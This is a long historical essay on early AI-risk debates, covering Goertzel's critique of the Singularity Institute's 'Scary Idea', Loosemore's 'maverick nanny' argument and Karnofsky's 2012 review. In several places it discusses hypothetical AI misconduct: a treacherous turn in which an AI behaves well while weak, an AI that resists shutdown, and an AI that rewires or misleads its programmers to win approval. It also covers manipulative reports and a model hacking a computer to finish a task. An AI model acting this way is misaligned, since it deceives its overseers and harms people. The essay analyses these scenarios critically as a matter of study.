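Goertzel had close ties to the institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and he took the title of Director of Research at the institute. By his own account, OpenCog was the only institute research he directed. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In October 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" on his blog. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the essay on its website.

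Goertzel wrote it partly in response to comments on an earlier post about OpenCog. Several commenters had told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was much the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped his project would fail. Others sent him similar messages in private. One commenter said that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, and he later stressed that its leaders had not written such comments. Still, it was fairly natural for people who believed that a working OpenCog would kill everyone to hope that the project would fail.

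Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". This is similar to the extinction claim but stronger because it requires proof, and builders might make an AGI safe without being able to prove it. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he said nobody had given a good reason to think it probably would. He named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as others who knew the institute's view well and did not share it.

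Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself from four claims. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly come to have little or no respect for them. Third, once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it. Fourth, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it begins with a provably Friendly design. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises.

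Goertzel found the point about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might come to feel connected with the rest of the universe and lose any wish to crush other beings, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

He doubted that human values are fragile. They have changed over time and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI. This is a weak reply to Yudkowsky, because all those changes took place among creatures with human brains. They show that human values can vary a good deal without disaster, but they are little evidence about a mind that lacks some of those values altogether.

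Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but could not estimate the odds. He thought one very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, a level he expected AGI to reach somewhat gradually. He also had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes if a hard takeoff began with an AGI that seemed friendly but was not provably so. He expected the outcome to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify over years of experiments.

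Goertzel was right that showing a disaster to be possible does not show it to be likely, and his uncertainty about how a hard takeoff would turn out is a good reason to reject "highly likely". But the same uncertainty means the essay cannot establish that the danger is small. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction.

### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Proofs apply to mathematical objects, and a proof about a physical computer has to assume some theory of physics, which scientists may later revise. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a goal precise enough for a proof. He also suspected that any system achieving high general intelligence on a realistic amount of hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI and came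 closer than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

His scepticism has held up well, since nobody has produced such a proof for a practical AGI. But it does not help his case against the Scary Idea. If an AGI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone, and a proof is impossible, the outlook is worse than the institute said. Only someone who already believes that AGI can be safe without a proof would find that impossibility reassuring.

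Goertzel proposed instead that researchers build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. They would use the results to work towards a solid theory. Humanity would then choose what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and keep dangerous technologies from going wrong.

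Goertzel understood why the institute's supporters would object. Studying an artificial toddler would be reckless if it might suddenly rewrite itself into a superintelligence. But he thought that could not happen until long after the toddler stage, so he saw little risk of this kind in the early experiments. The disagreement about method was therefore largely about takeoff speed, much like the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky two years before.

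Goertzel also thought caution had downsides. People die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and he joked that if building AGI was a Holocaust, then refusing to build it was killing his grandmother. He also expected to need an AGI's help against other dangerous technologies.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. Between January and March 2012, he and Goertzel exchanged long messages for publication. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they agreed that AGI was likely in the 21st century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Goertzel said his essay still reflected his basic opinion.

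Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, told a class he was teaching at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, raise it carefully and make it part of society. She then fell back on the claim that there was at least some risk, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had nearly the same conversation with several others from the institute, including Yudkowsky.

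Goertzel was paraphrasing, though he added that anyone could look up the recording. If his paraphrase is accurate, Salamon defended a strong claim by arguing only for a weaker one, which Goertzel had never denied. The weaker claim may well be a reason for great caution, but it does not justify telling students that destruction is almost certain.

Goertzel wanted the institute to publicly either withdraw the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

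This was a considerable admission from the head of an organisation nearly twelve years old about its best-known belief, and it confirmed what Shulman had told Kruel in 2010. There was still an argument for the belief. A reader who commented below the dialogue found the complaint strange and set out the case in a few lines. But those lines mostly repeated the points Goertzel disputed, and he needed reasons for them more than a restatement.

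Goertzel did less well on the subject of goals. He found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would want to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, a goal he called stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here. The goal was obviously stupid by Goertzel's standards, but a machine with that goal would have no reason to apply them, and changing the goal would lead to fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

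Goertzel's best answer was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real intelligent system may run partly on processes that serve no stated goal. He added that it may drift away from some goals as it deals with the world. He admitted that he couldn't rigorously show it would drift away from this goal, but pointed out that the institute had no rigorous argument that such a machine was possible.

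Some readers thought less of Goertzel after the exchange. One wrote that it had significantly lowered the probability that he was a careful thinker about AI. Another wondered whether to believe a little less in intelligence explosions because Goertzel believed in them too. Goertzel had also told Muehlhauser that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. That is a fair reason to be wary of his intuitions, but it has no bearing on whether the institute had published its argument.

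### What Goertzel conceded in 2015

By 2015 Bostrom had written the careful statement that Goertzel had asked for. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom had presented the Scary Idea more rigorously and soberly than anyone at the institute, but that his arguments for it were no stronger than the institute's.

Goertzel boiled the view of Bostrom and Yudkowsky down to six claims and said how far he agreed with each.

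| Claim | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| Known physics very likely allows superintelligence | Tends to agree |
| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it | Tends to agree |
| People will usually find its course very hard to predict | Tends to agree |
| An AGI with human-friendly goals that can freely modify itself will probably end up with different goals | Tends to agree |
| Its new goals will most likely have little in common with human values | Partly agrees |
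| This would quite likely end the human race | "Not so much" |

This was a large concession, because Goertzel's plan for a safe AGI was to give it friendly goals and raise it well, and he now thought it would probably abandon those goals if it could rewrite itself freely. He even partly accepted that it would end up caring about something foreign to human values. By then, he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what such an AGI would do to people.

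He thought very advanced AGIs might go somewhere people cannot detect and leave humanity alone. He wrote that people cannot predict this any better than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison supports his claim that nobody knows what AGIs will do, but it is not very comforting, because builders destroy ant colonies that are in their way.

The usual reason for expecting AGIs to come into conflict with humanity is Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Goertzel thought this projected animal concerns onto minds unlike any animal's, as a dog might imagine that a super-dog would live for meat and sex. He also argued that AGIs that did not care about preserving themselves or their goals would win any struggle for power, because they would be free to design the strongest successors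 they could. This is a clever objection to the idea that AIs must want to survive, but a contest that rewards the strongest successors gives the winners no particular reason to spare people, and they would still need resources.

Goertzel's better argument concerned the AGIs people would actually build. Bostrom had written that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to turn spontaneously into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. Something possible in principle can be fantastically unlikely, which is why nobody worries about this. He argued that people will design and teach the first AGIs, which will then develop through contact with the world, so their goals will not be random. He also observed that Bostrom never plainly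 stated that disaster was probable, yet titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and included no matching chapter on utopia.

Bostrom's reply to the proposal to learn by experiment was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour in early systems proves little. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely, and suggested testing weaker AIs to learn when such turns happen. These tests can show whether weak AIs deceive people when they have the chance, but they can't fully establish how an AI will behave once it no longer needs anybody's approval, because the testing has to take place before then.

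Goertzel had an interest in believing that his own work would not kill humanity. But he openly acknowledged how much his optimism relied on intuition, and wrote that neither he nor those who disagreed could prove their view.

### Loosemore's ban from SL4

Richard Loosemore taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in upstate New York and also worked on cognitive science and AI. Yudkowsky banned him from the SL4 mailing list in August 2006, and people were still arguing about the ban years later.

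The surviving messages are about psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a draft chapter on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the standard experiment, psychologists describe Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

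In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* on 3 May, Loosemore (2006) disputed Yudkowsky's account of the conjunction fallacy. He thought that in ordinary conversation people would quite likely take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, which would make their answer perfectly sensible. He also thought the habits of mind behind such answers might be useful parts of human intelligence, and that researchers were too quick to treat them as mere mistakes.

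On 25 August Yudkowsky wrote that experimenters had tested and refuted the conversational explanation many times, and that Loosemore did not know the field existed. Loosemore had described trying another of the experiments, in which people choose among strings of the letters G and R, and picking a longer string over the shorter one because he was looking at the proportions of the letters. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard result, with the standard explanation that people judge how typical something looks instead of how probable it is. He expressly declined to accuse Loosemore of bluffing, because he thought Loosemore was too ignorant of the field to know that he was ignorant.

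Yudkowsky was right about the strings and that researchers already treated such habits as useful shortcuts that sometimes mislead. He was less careful in judging how well Loosemore knew the research. Loosemore had named several psychologists who he thought agreed with him. Yudkowsky looked up two, found no papers by them in the field, and concluded that Loosemore did not know who worked in it. But the list also included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, both well-known researchers on human judgement.

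The next day Loosemore was reposting his old messages to the list in numbered parts. The ninth part of Loosemore (2006), *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, returns to the quarrel over Linda.

Loosemore later gave a different account of the reasons for the ban. He said he had been raising technical objections to the institute's ideas about how AIs would be motivated, and that Yudkowsky had answered with a long series of insults. When Loosemore offered to let any outside expert settle the argument, Yudkowsky denounced him, expelled him and told the list to stop discussing it. Loosemore also accused Yudkowsky of quoting him out of context, and said that the institute's supporters used the ban against him for years. Muehlhauser wrote that Loosemore's messages had been dishonest, which Loosemore denied.

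Another member of the list, who had seen many of the messages, remembered Loosemore as often undiplomatic but obviously not a troll, and said that traffic on SL4 fell for months after he left. Yudkowsky had the stronger case about the experiments, but that was a poor reason to expel anyone. He was also Loosemore's main opponent and had the power to end the discussion, so the ban looked like a way to win it. None of this shows whether Loosemore was right about AI.

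### The maverick nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) objected to MIRI's ideas about AI motivation. The title refers to a story the psychologist Gary Marcus told in the *New Yorker* about an all-powerful computer that has to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. MIRI had published a similar story, in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

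Loosemore thought these stories contradicted themselves. The AI is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that being kind to people may require doing something to them violently against their will. People would question the sanity of a person who suggested putting humanity in jars, and Loosemore did not see why the same suggestion should count as superintelligent when it came from a machine.

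Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error can make it act against their intentions, and that the drip is plainly the result of such an error. According to him, the story works only if the nanny doesn't care, because it treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He called this assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility".

But Loosemore argued that an intelligent machine would know the doctrine is false. Many of its concepts would be vague, its information might be out of date and its probabilities could be mistaken. Its designers might have introduced faults when they updated its software. It would also have to cut its calculations short for lack of time, and the stopping point could affect the answer. He concluded that no coherent system could know all this and still act as if it were infallible.

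In a longer version for LessWrong, he added that an AI that ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence before. It would have made so many mistakes during its development that it would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anybody.

Loosemore blamed the mistake on an old picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximizes a number calculated from them. He preferred what he called "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. He argued that such a system would constantly weigh context, and that no single badly written goal could control it. He wrote that nobody had ever built a human-level mind of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion humans already had minds of the second kind. He even predicted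 that a badly designed logical AI would notice its own internal contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

Furcas gave a short answer on LessWrong, in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* Furcas agreed that the doctrine was crazy but said Yudkowsky didn't believe it. In Furcas's account, Yudkowsky's AI would listen to the protests and fully understand that its programmers had not wanted the drip. It would go ahead because they had given it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of doing what they wanted. Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, had already made this reply in the title of a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

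Some invented numbers show why the nanny does not have to think itself infallible. Suppose it is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Happiness as its code measures it | Value to its programmers |
|---|---|---|
| A dopamine drip for everyone | 100 | −100 |
| Ordinary help with people's lives | 60 | 60 |

A nanny that ranks plans by the middle column chooses the drip. When the programmers protest, it learns more about the right-hand column, which doesn't affect its choice. It can also allow for errors in its own reasoning. If it thinks the drip has a 30 per cent chance of failing and scoring nothing, the drip still averages 70, which beats 60. If somebody shows it that the chance of failure is 50 per cent, the average falls to 50 and it changes its mind. So it can respond to evidence that the drip won't work and still choose without regard to whether anybody wants it.

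The two sides were using the word "error" for different things. Loosemore sees the drip as an error in the nanny's reasoning, because it has misunderstood what "make people happy" means. Furcas thinks the programmers made the error by writing down the wrong goal, which the nanny correctly pursues. Loosemore is right if the goal is an English sentence that the nanny has to interpret, since a machine that takes "happy" to mean only dopamine has misunderstood the word. But if the goal is the number in the middle column, there is no instruction to misinterpret, and Furcas is right.

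The institute's writers were partly responsible for the confusion. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" that follows precise instructions literally, which makes the problem sound like poor comprehension. Loosemore also said that when he presented the paper at a workshop, Omohundro agreed without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were discussing.

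Loosemore's more practical suggestion was checking code that makes the AI ask its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea but warned that an AI meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they said yes. Loosemore replied that rewiring their brains is also a plan, so the AI would have to ask about that first. This is a good answer if the check covers every action and outranks every other goal. The programmers would still have to define consent, which is difficult. An AI might follow the rule but win approval with a misleading description of its plan, and even a truthful description may be too complicated for the programmers to judge.

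The reply about caring shows that a superintelligence could understand people and ignore their wishes, but not that builders are likely to make one that does. They could try to make it care about the right-hand column, and its grasp of what people mean would then help it serve them. Bensinger argued that they have to succeed at the outset, while the AI is still weak enough to control. Loosemore expected even a badly built AI to repair itself. But the nanny has no reason to do so, because a nanny that cared about the right-hand column would give up the drip and score only 60 by the current nanny's measure.

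### Understanding and behaviour in modern AI

In one respect, the AIs that companies have since built are more like Loosemore's than the institute's. They are large neural networks, which spread meanings over many simple elements, and they usually understand what people intend. A chatbot asked to help make people happy does not propose a dopamine drip, so the literal-minded genie is a poor picture of present AI. Loosemore also predicted that systems of his preferred kind would be inherently stable, but understanding what people intend does not guarantee that.

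Researchers can look for the gap that Furcas and Bensinger described by comparing a model's answers about an act with its conduct. For example, a model might break into a stranger's computer to finish a task but, when asked separately about such a break-in, answer that it would be harmful.

Such a result would count against Loosemore, because the model could recognise the harm and went ahead anyway. But it would not prove that the model knew and didn't care. The model might have been so focused on its task that it failed to use what it knew, as people sometimes do, and training might correct that more easily than lasting indifference.

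Training would also have to work in cases the builders didn't think to include. A model that stops breaking into computers in one kind of test may have learned to respect other people's property, or it may have learned only to pass that kind of test.

Nobody can tell which from the theory of possible minds, and this supports Goertzel's 2010 call for experiments on early systems. But he wanted humanity to use those experiments to develop a solid theory before deciding whether to go on to superhuman AI. Researchers do not have that theory yet, and companies are building more capable models anyway.

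## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 review of the Singularity Institute and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky thought that an unfriendly AGI could wipe out humanity, but he advised people not to give money to the Singularity Institute. He co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, and donors kept asking him about the institute. In May 2012 he answered them with "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a long LessWrong post that criticised the institute's theory, plan and management. By 2016 he was advocating work on the danger the institute had warned about.

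### The institute in 2011

Karnofsky had interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute in February 2011. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, president Michael Vassar $60,000, and Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows received room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, or between a third and a half of the total.

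Some of the work had no obvious connection with AI. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that making sense of the world is a skill. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, though they thought a project to build a Friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year.

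Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that he accepted many of its most controversial views but saw little evidence that its staff were the right people to act on them. He suggested that they prove themselves on something harmless, such as software for speech recognition or translation. They answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might be dangerous. This was consistent with their beliefs, but it left donors with even less evidence of whether the staff were competent.

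### Two estimates above 90 per cent

The 2012 review asks readers to imagine that the institute has designed a superhuman AGI, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked a formal argument that its goals are Friendly. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on. He argued that the programmers' idea of what is good might be catastrophic, or the formal version might not match the idea. The AGI might also have a flawed model of the world, which nobody would notice until it had already changed a great deal. He quoted a LessWrong member, Wei Dai, who pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still find mistakes in their proofs that systems are secure, or in the definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct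 them along the way.

On this point Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute. If the most careful project imaginable would probably end in disaster, then a careless project that built the same kind of machine probably would too.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, asked how anyone could know in advance that all those intelligent people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but that the problem must be finite because a brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He also said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. The proof would show that the AGI kept its goals when it rewrote itself, and most of the work would be choosing the right thing to prove.

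Yudkowsky was right to question Karnofsky's figure, since Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for it. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses, and he thought neither condition held. In 2024 MIRI announced that its research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That position was much closer to Karnofsky's pessimism, although lack of time had not been Karnofsky's main reason for it.

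Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that specialised AIs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that a theory from 2012 would be useless. He had told a supporter of the institute that some of its work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He observed that programmers rarely separate intelligence from helpfulness. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He therefore thought that making an AI work at all might also make it behave well.

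Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted to train experts who could judge whatever kind of AI appeared, so it did not have to predict the design. He also denied that the case depended on a hard takeoff. He argued that computers might be so plentiful by the time somebody wrote the first AGI program that people could soon run ten billion copies, and that machines would then dominate even if none improved itself.

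Karnofsky was partly right about this. Companies now make chatbots polite and helpful through much the same training that makes them useful, and they have done so without a finished theory of Friendliness. But the distinction still matters, because a model can be very good at a task and yet do it in a way its makers would forbid.

Karnofsky did not multiply his two estimates, but together they imply that the institute's plan is unlikely to work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Friendliness matters and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that a carefully checked Friendly AGI turns out well. The plan then has a 1 per cent chance of working, even if the institute builds the first AGI. Kruel's chain of premises involves the same kind of calculation.

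### A tool or an agent

The best-known part of the review uses Google Maps as an example of what Karnofsky called a tool. The program scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. The user can then ignore that route or change the settings to get another. Nothing the program does depends on whether the user takes the route, so tricking them into taking it would serve no purpose.

He thought an AGI could work in the same way. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. A tool AGI might also help them work out how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky had already raised the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype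 and a donor to the institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published.

Karnofsky was bothered that the institute seemed to assume AGI would be an agent. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper on AI "drives" defines an AI as a system with goals. A machine that only displays answers falls outside that definition, so the argument that an AI would resist being switched off does not apply to it.

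Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but is hard to turn into a program. An AGI could not check every possible plan, though Karnofsky's sketch of the program assumed it could, so it would need a way to choose which plans to consider. It would also have to explain its plans. The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by searching billions of sequences, too many for anyone to follow as an explanation. If the programmers told the AGI to prefer plans that people could understand, it would be choosing its words for their effect on people.

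Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks an AGI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AGI answers that the patient will soon die of it, and says this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. The AGI only displayed a report, but it picked that report because the patient's reaction would score well. Karnofsky could reply that his tool would not choose its reports by their consequences. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had shown how to write such a program for a superhuman planner.

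He also rejected the idea that most software is a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, and trading programs buy shares in microseconds. People notice the software that shows them suggestions because they can see it working.

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that programmers make the AGI print its plan and answer questions about it, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry the plan out. Yudkowsky doubted that they could read the plan, since an AGI might represent the world in ways nobody recognised. Karnofsky replied that he could not read Google Maps' raw calculations either, but had no trouble using them when they were displayed as a map. Yudkowsky told him to train a neural network and then ask it why it had classified something as it did. Yudkowsky thought that keeping even parts of his own AI understandable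 might be 30 per cent of the difficulty of building it, and that his plans might fail at that point.

### Management, output and a theft

Karnofsky thought that an institute with such ambitions needed exceptional people, and he saw little evidence that it had them. Its best-known supporters were Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but their talks gave him the impression that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil looked to transparency and strong institutions for safety. The institute published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on Friendly AI. It had also set few goals that an outsider could check, beyond basic ones such as a new website.

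Karnofsky particularly disliked the staff's belief that they were more rational than other people. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not prove that the author can play. He expected people with special insight into rationality to have successful companies, major prizes or clear innovations to their names. He feared that, without such evidence, the belief would encourage the staff to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning instead of improving their own arguments. Muehlhauser replied that rationality only weakly predicts success, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. That is a fair defence of the staff's lack of achievements, but it is not evidence that they were unusually rational. Muehlhauser also admitted that they had often overestimated themselves.

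In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, or 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky blamed the hiring, the internal controls or both, and said the institute had never explained the matter properly in public. Muehlhauser answered that two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won court judgments against both for the full amount in 2012, but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

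Muehlhauser had read a draft of the review, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. In it, Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. He was harsher in the comments. Yudkowsky had written there that recent improvements would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that the donor database, the strategic plan, the tracking of expenses and the proper bookkeeping were "all literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". When he took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute hoped to teach rationality, and Muehlhauser blamed its failings on "a gap in general rationality".

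Yudkowsky said he had not meant to blame a shortage of money. He said he had known he could not run the institute himself, and the donations had kept it going until it found somebody who could. Another reader, who had watched several charities grow out of volunteer groups, thought it normal for such charities to take years to learn the basics.

By then the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and several people were checking them regularly. It had also begun publishing monthly updates and was moving its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Many of these reforms came before the review, so Karnofsky cannot have caused them, though he may have made them harder to abandon. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) describes a more orderly division of work that October. Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration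 and the research workshops, while Paul Christiano developed mathematics from one of the workshops. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much because, with all of humanity at stake, even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky had named after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger says, "Give me five dollars, or I'll use my magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people." The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can still get the money from anyone who simply multiplies the harm by its probability, by naming a large enough number of victims.

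GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives Karnofsky's answer, which starts from restaurant reviews. One restaurant averages 5 stars across three reviews, and another averages 4.75 across 200. Most people would sensibly trust the second rating more, because three reviews are weak evidence. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat rough estimates of a charity's value the same way. They should start from a prior, meaning what they would expect of such a charity before seeing the estimate, and adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

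Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the best combined figure is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the estimate. Each is weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty.

For example, suppose a donor expects a project to do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that it will do 10 units, but the estimate is so rough that its standard deviation is also 10. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 0.01:

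(1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) / (1 + 0.01) = 1.1 / 1.01 ≈ 1.09

So a claim of ten times as much good raises the donor's expectation by only 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on how reliable the estimate is:

| Estimated good | Standard deviation of the estimate | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

If a donor's uncertainty about a claim grows with its size, a wild enough claim will affect the donor less than a modest one, so the mugger's argument fails. A donor who instead gives every such claim a one in 10,000 chance of being true would value a promise of a billion units at 100,000 units, and would pay.

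Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped run Giving What We Can, which encourages giving to effective charities, accepted that donors should adjust rough estimates. But he argued in the comments that a bell curve is the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's. The curve makes extreme values practically impossible from the start. With the prior in the example, the chance that a project really does at least 10 units of good is less than one in a billion billion.

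Real projects may vary much more than that. Suppose that one in a thousand does 10,000 units of good and the rest do 1 unit each. The average is about 11 units, and a donor who ignores every extravagant claim will miss about nine-tenths of the good. Another reader showed how much the choice of prior matters for health charities. His starting estimate of the cost of saving a life ranged from $260 to $4,500, depending only on how widely he assumed the charities to differ.

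Karnofsky's method is therefore a good reason to distrust a huge claim with almost no support, but it cannot show that every project with a huge possible benefit is a bad bet. The institute's leaders also did not use the argument he was attacking. In the 2011 interview they told Karnofsky that others might invoke Pascal's mugging on their behalf, "but we don't". Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too, and thought disaster was likely rather than barely possible.

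This does not entirely remove the difficulty for a donor, because the chance that a particular $100 prevents a catastrophe can be minute even when the chance of the catastrophe is high. But much the same is true of voting or giving to medical research, and few people consider those to be cases of Pascal's mugging.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell and later became a large funder of AI safety. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once been sceptical of supporting work on the risks of advanced AI but now advocated it. He gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

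In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that an important subject would have recognised experts. Hardly any experts endorsed the institute, so he supposed that they had strong objections they were not bothering to publish. He thought one of those objections was probably about the difference between tools and agents.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and had no secret refutation. He came to believe that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise", and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

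The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, though clearer and more careful. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted much praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics' objections compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make Karnofsky's own argument about tools. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden objections.

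Most of this was evidence about experts rather than machines. It removed a reason to dismiss the institute's argument but didn't support the argument itself. His change of mind about tools, however, rested on technical developments. Deep learning was making AIs harder to inspect, and reinforcement learning, which trains AIs with rewards, looked like a quicker way to build an agent than a tool. In 2012 he had known that both were possible but had thought them unlikely.

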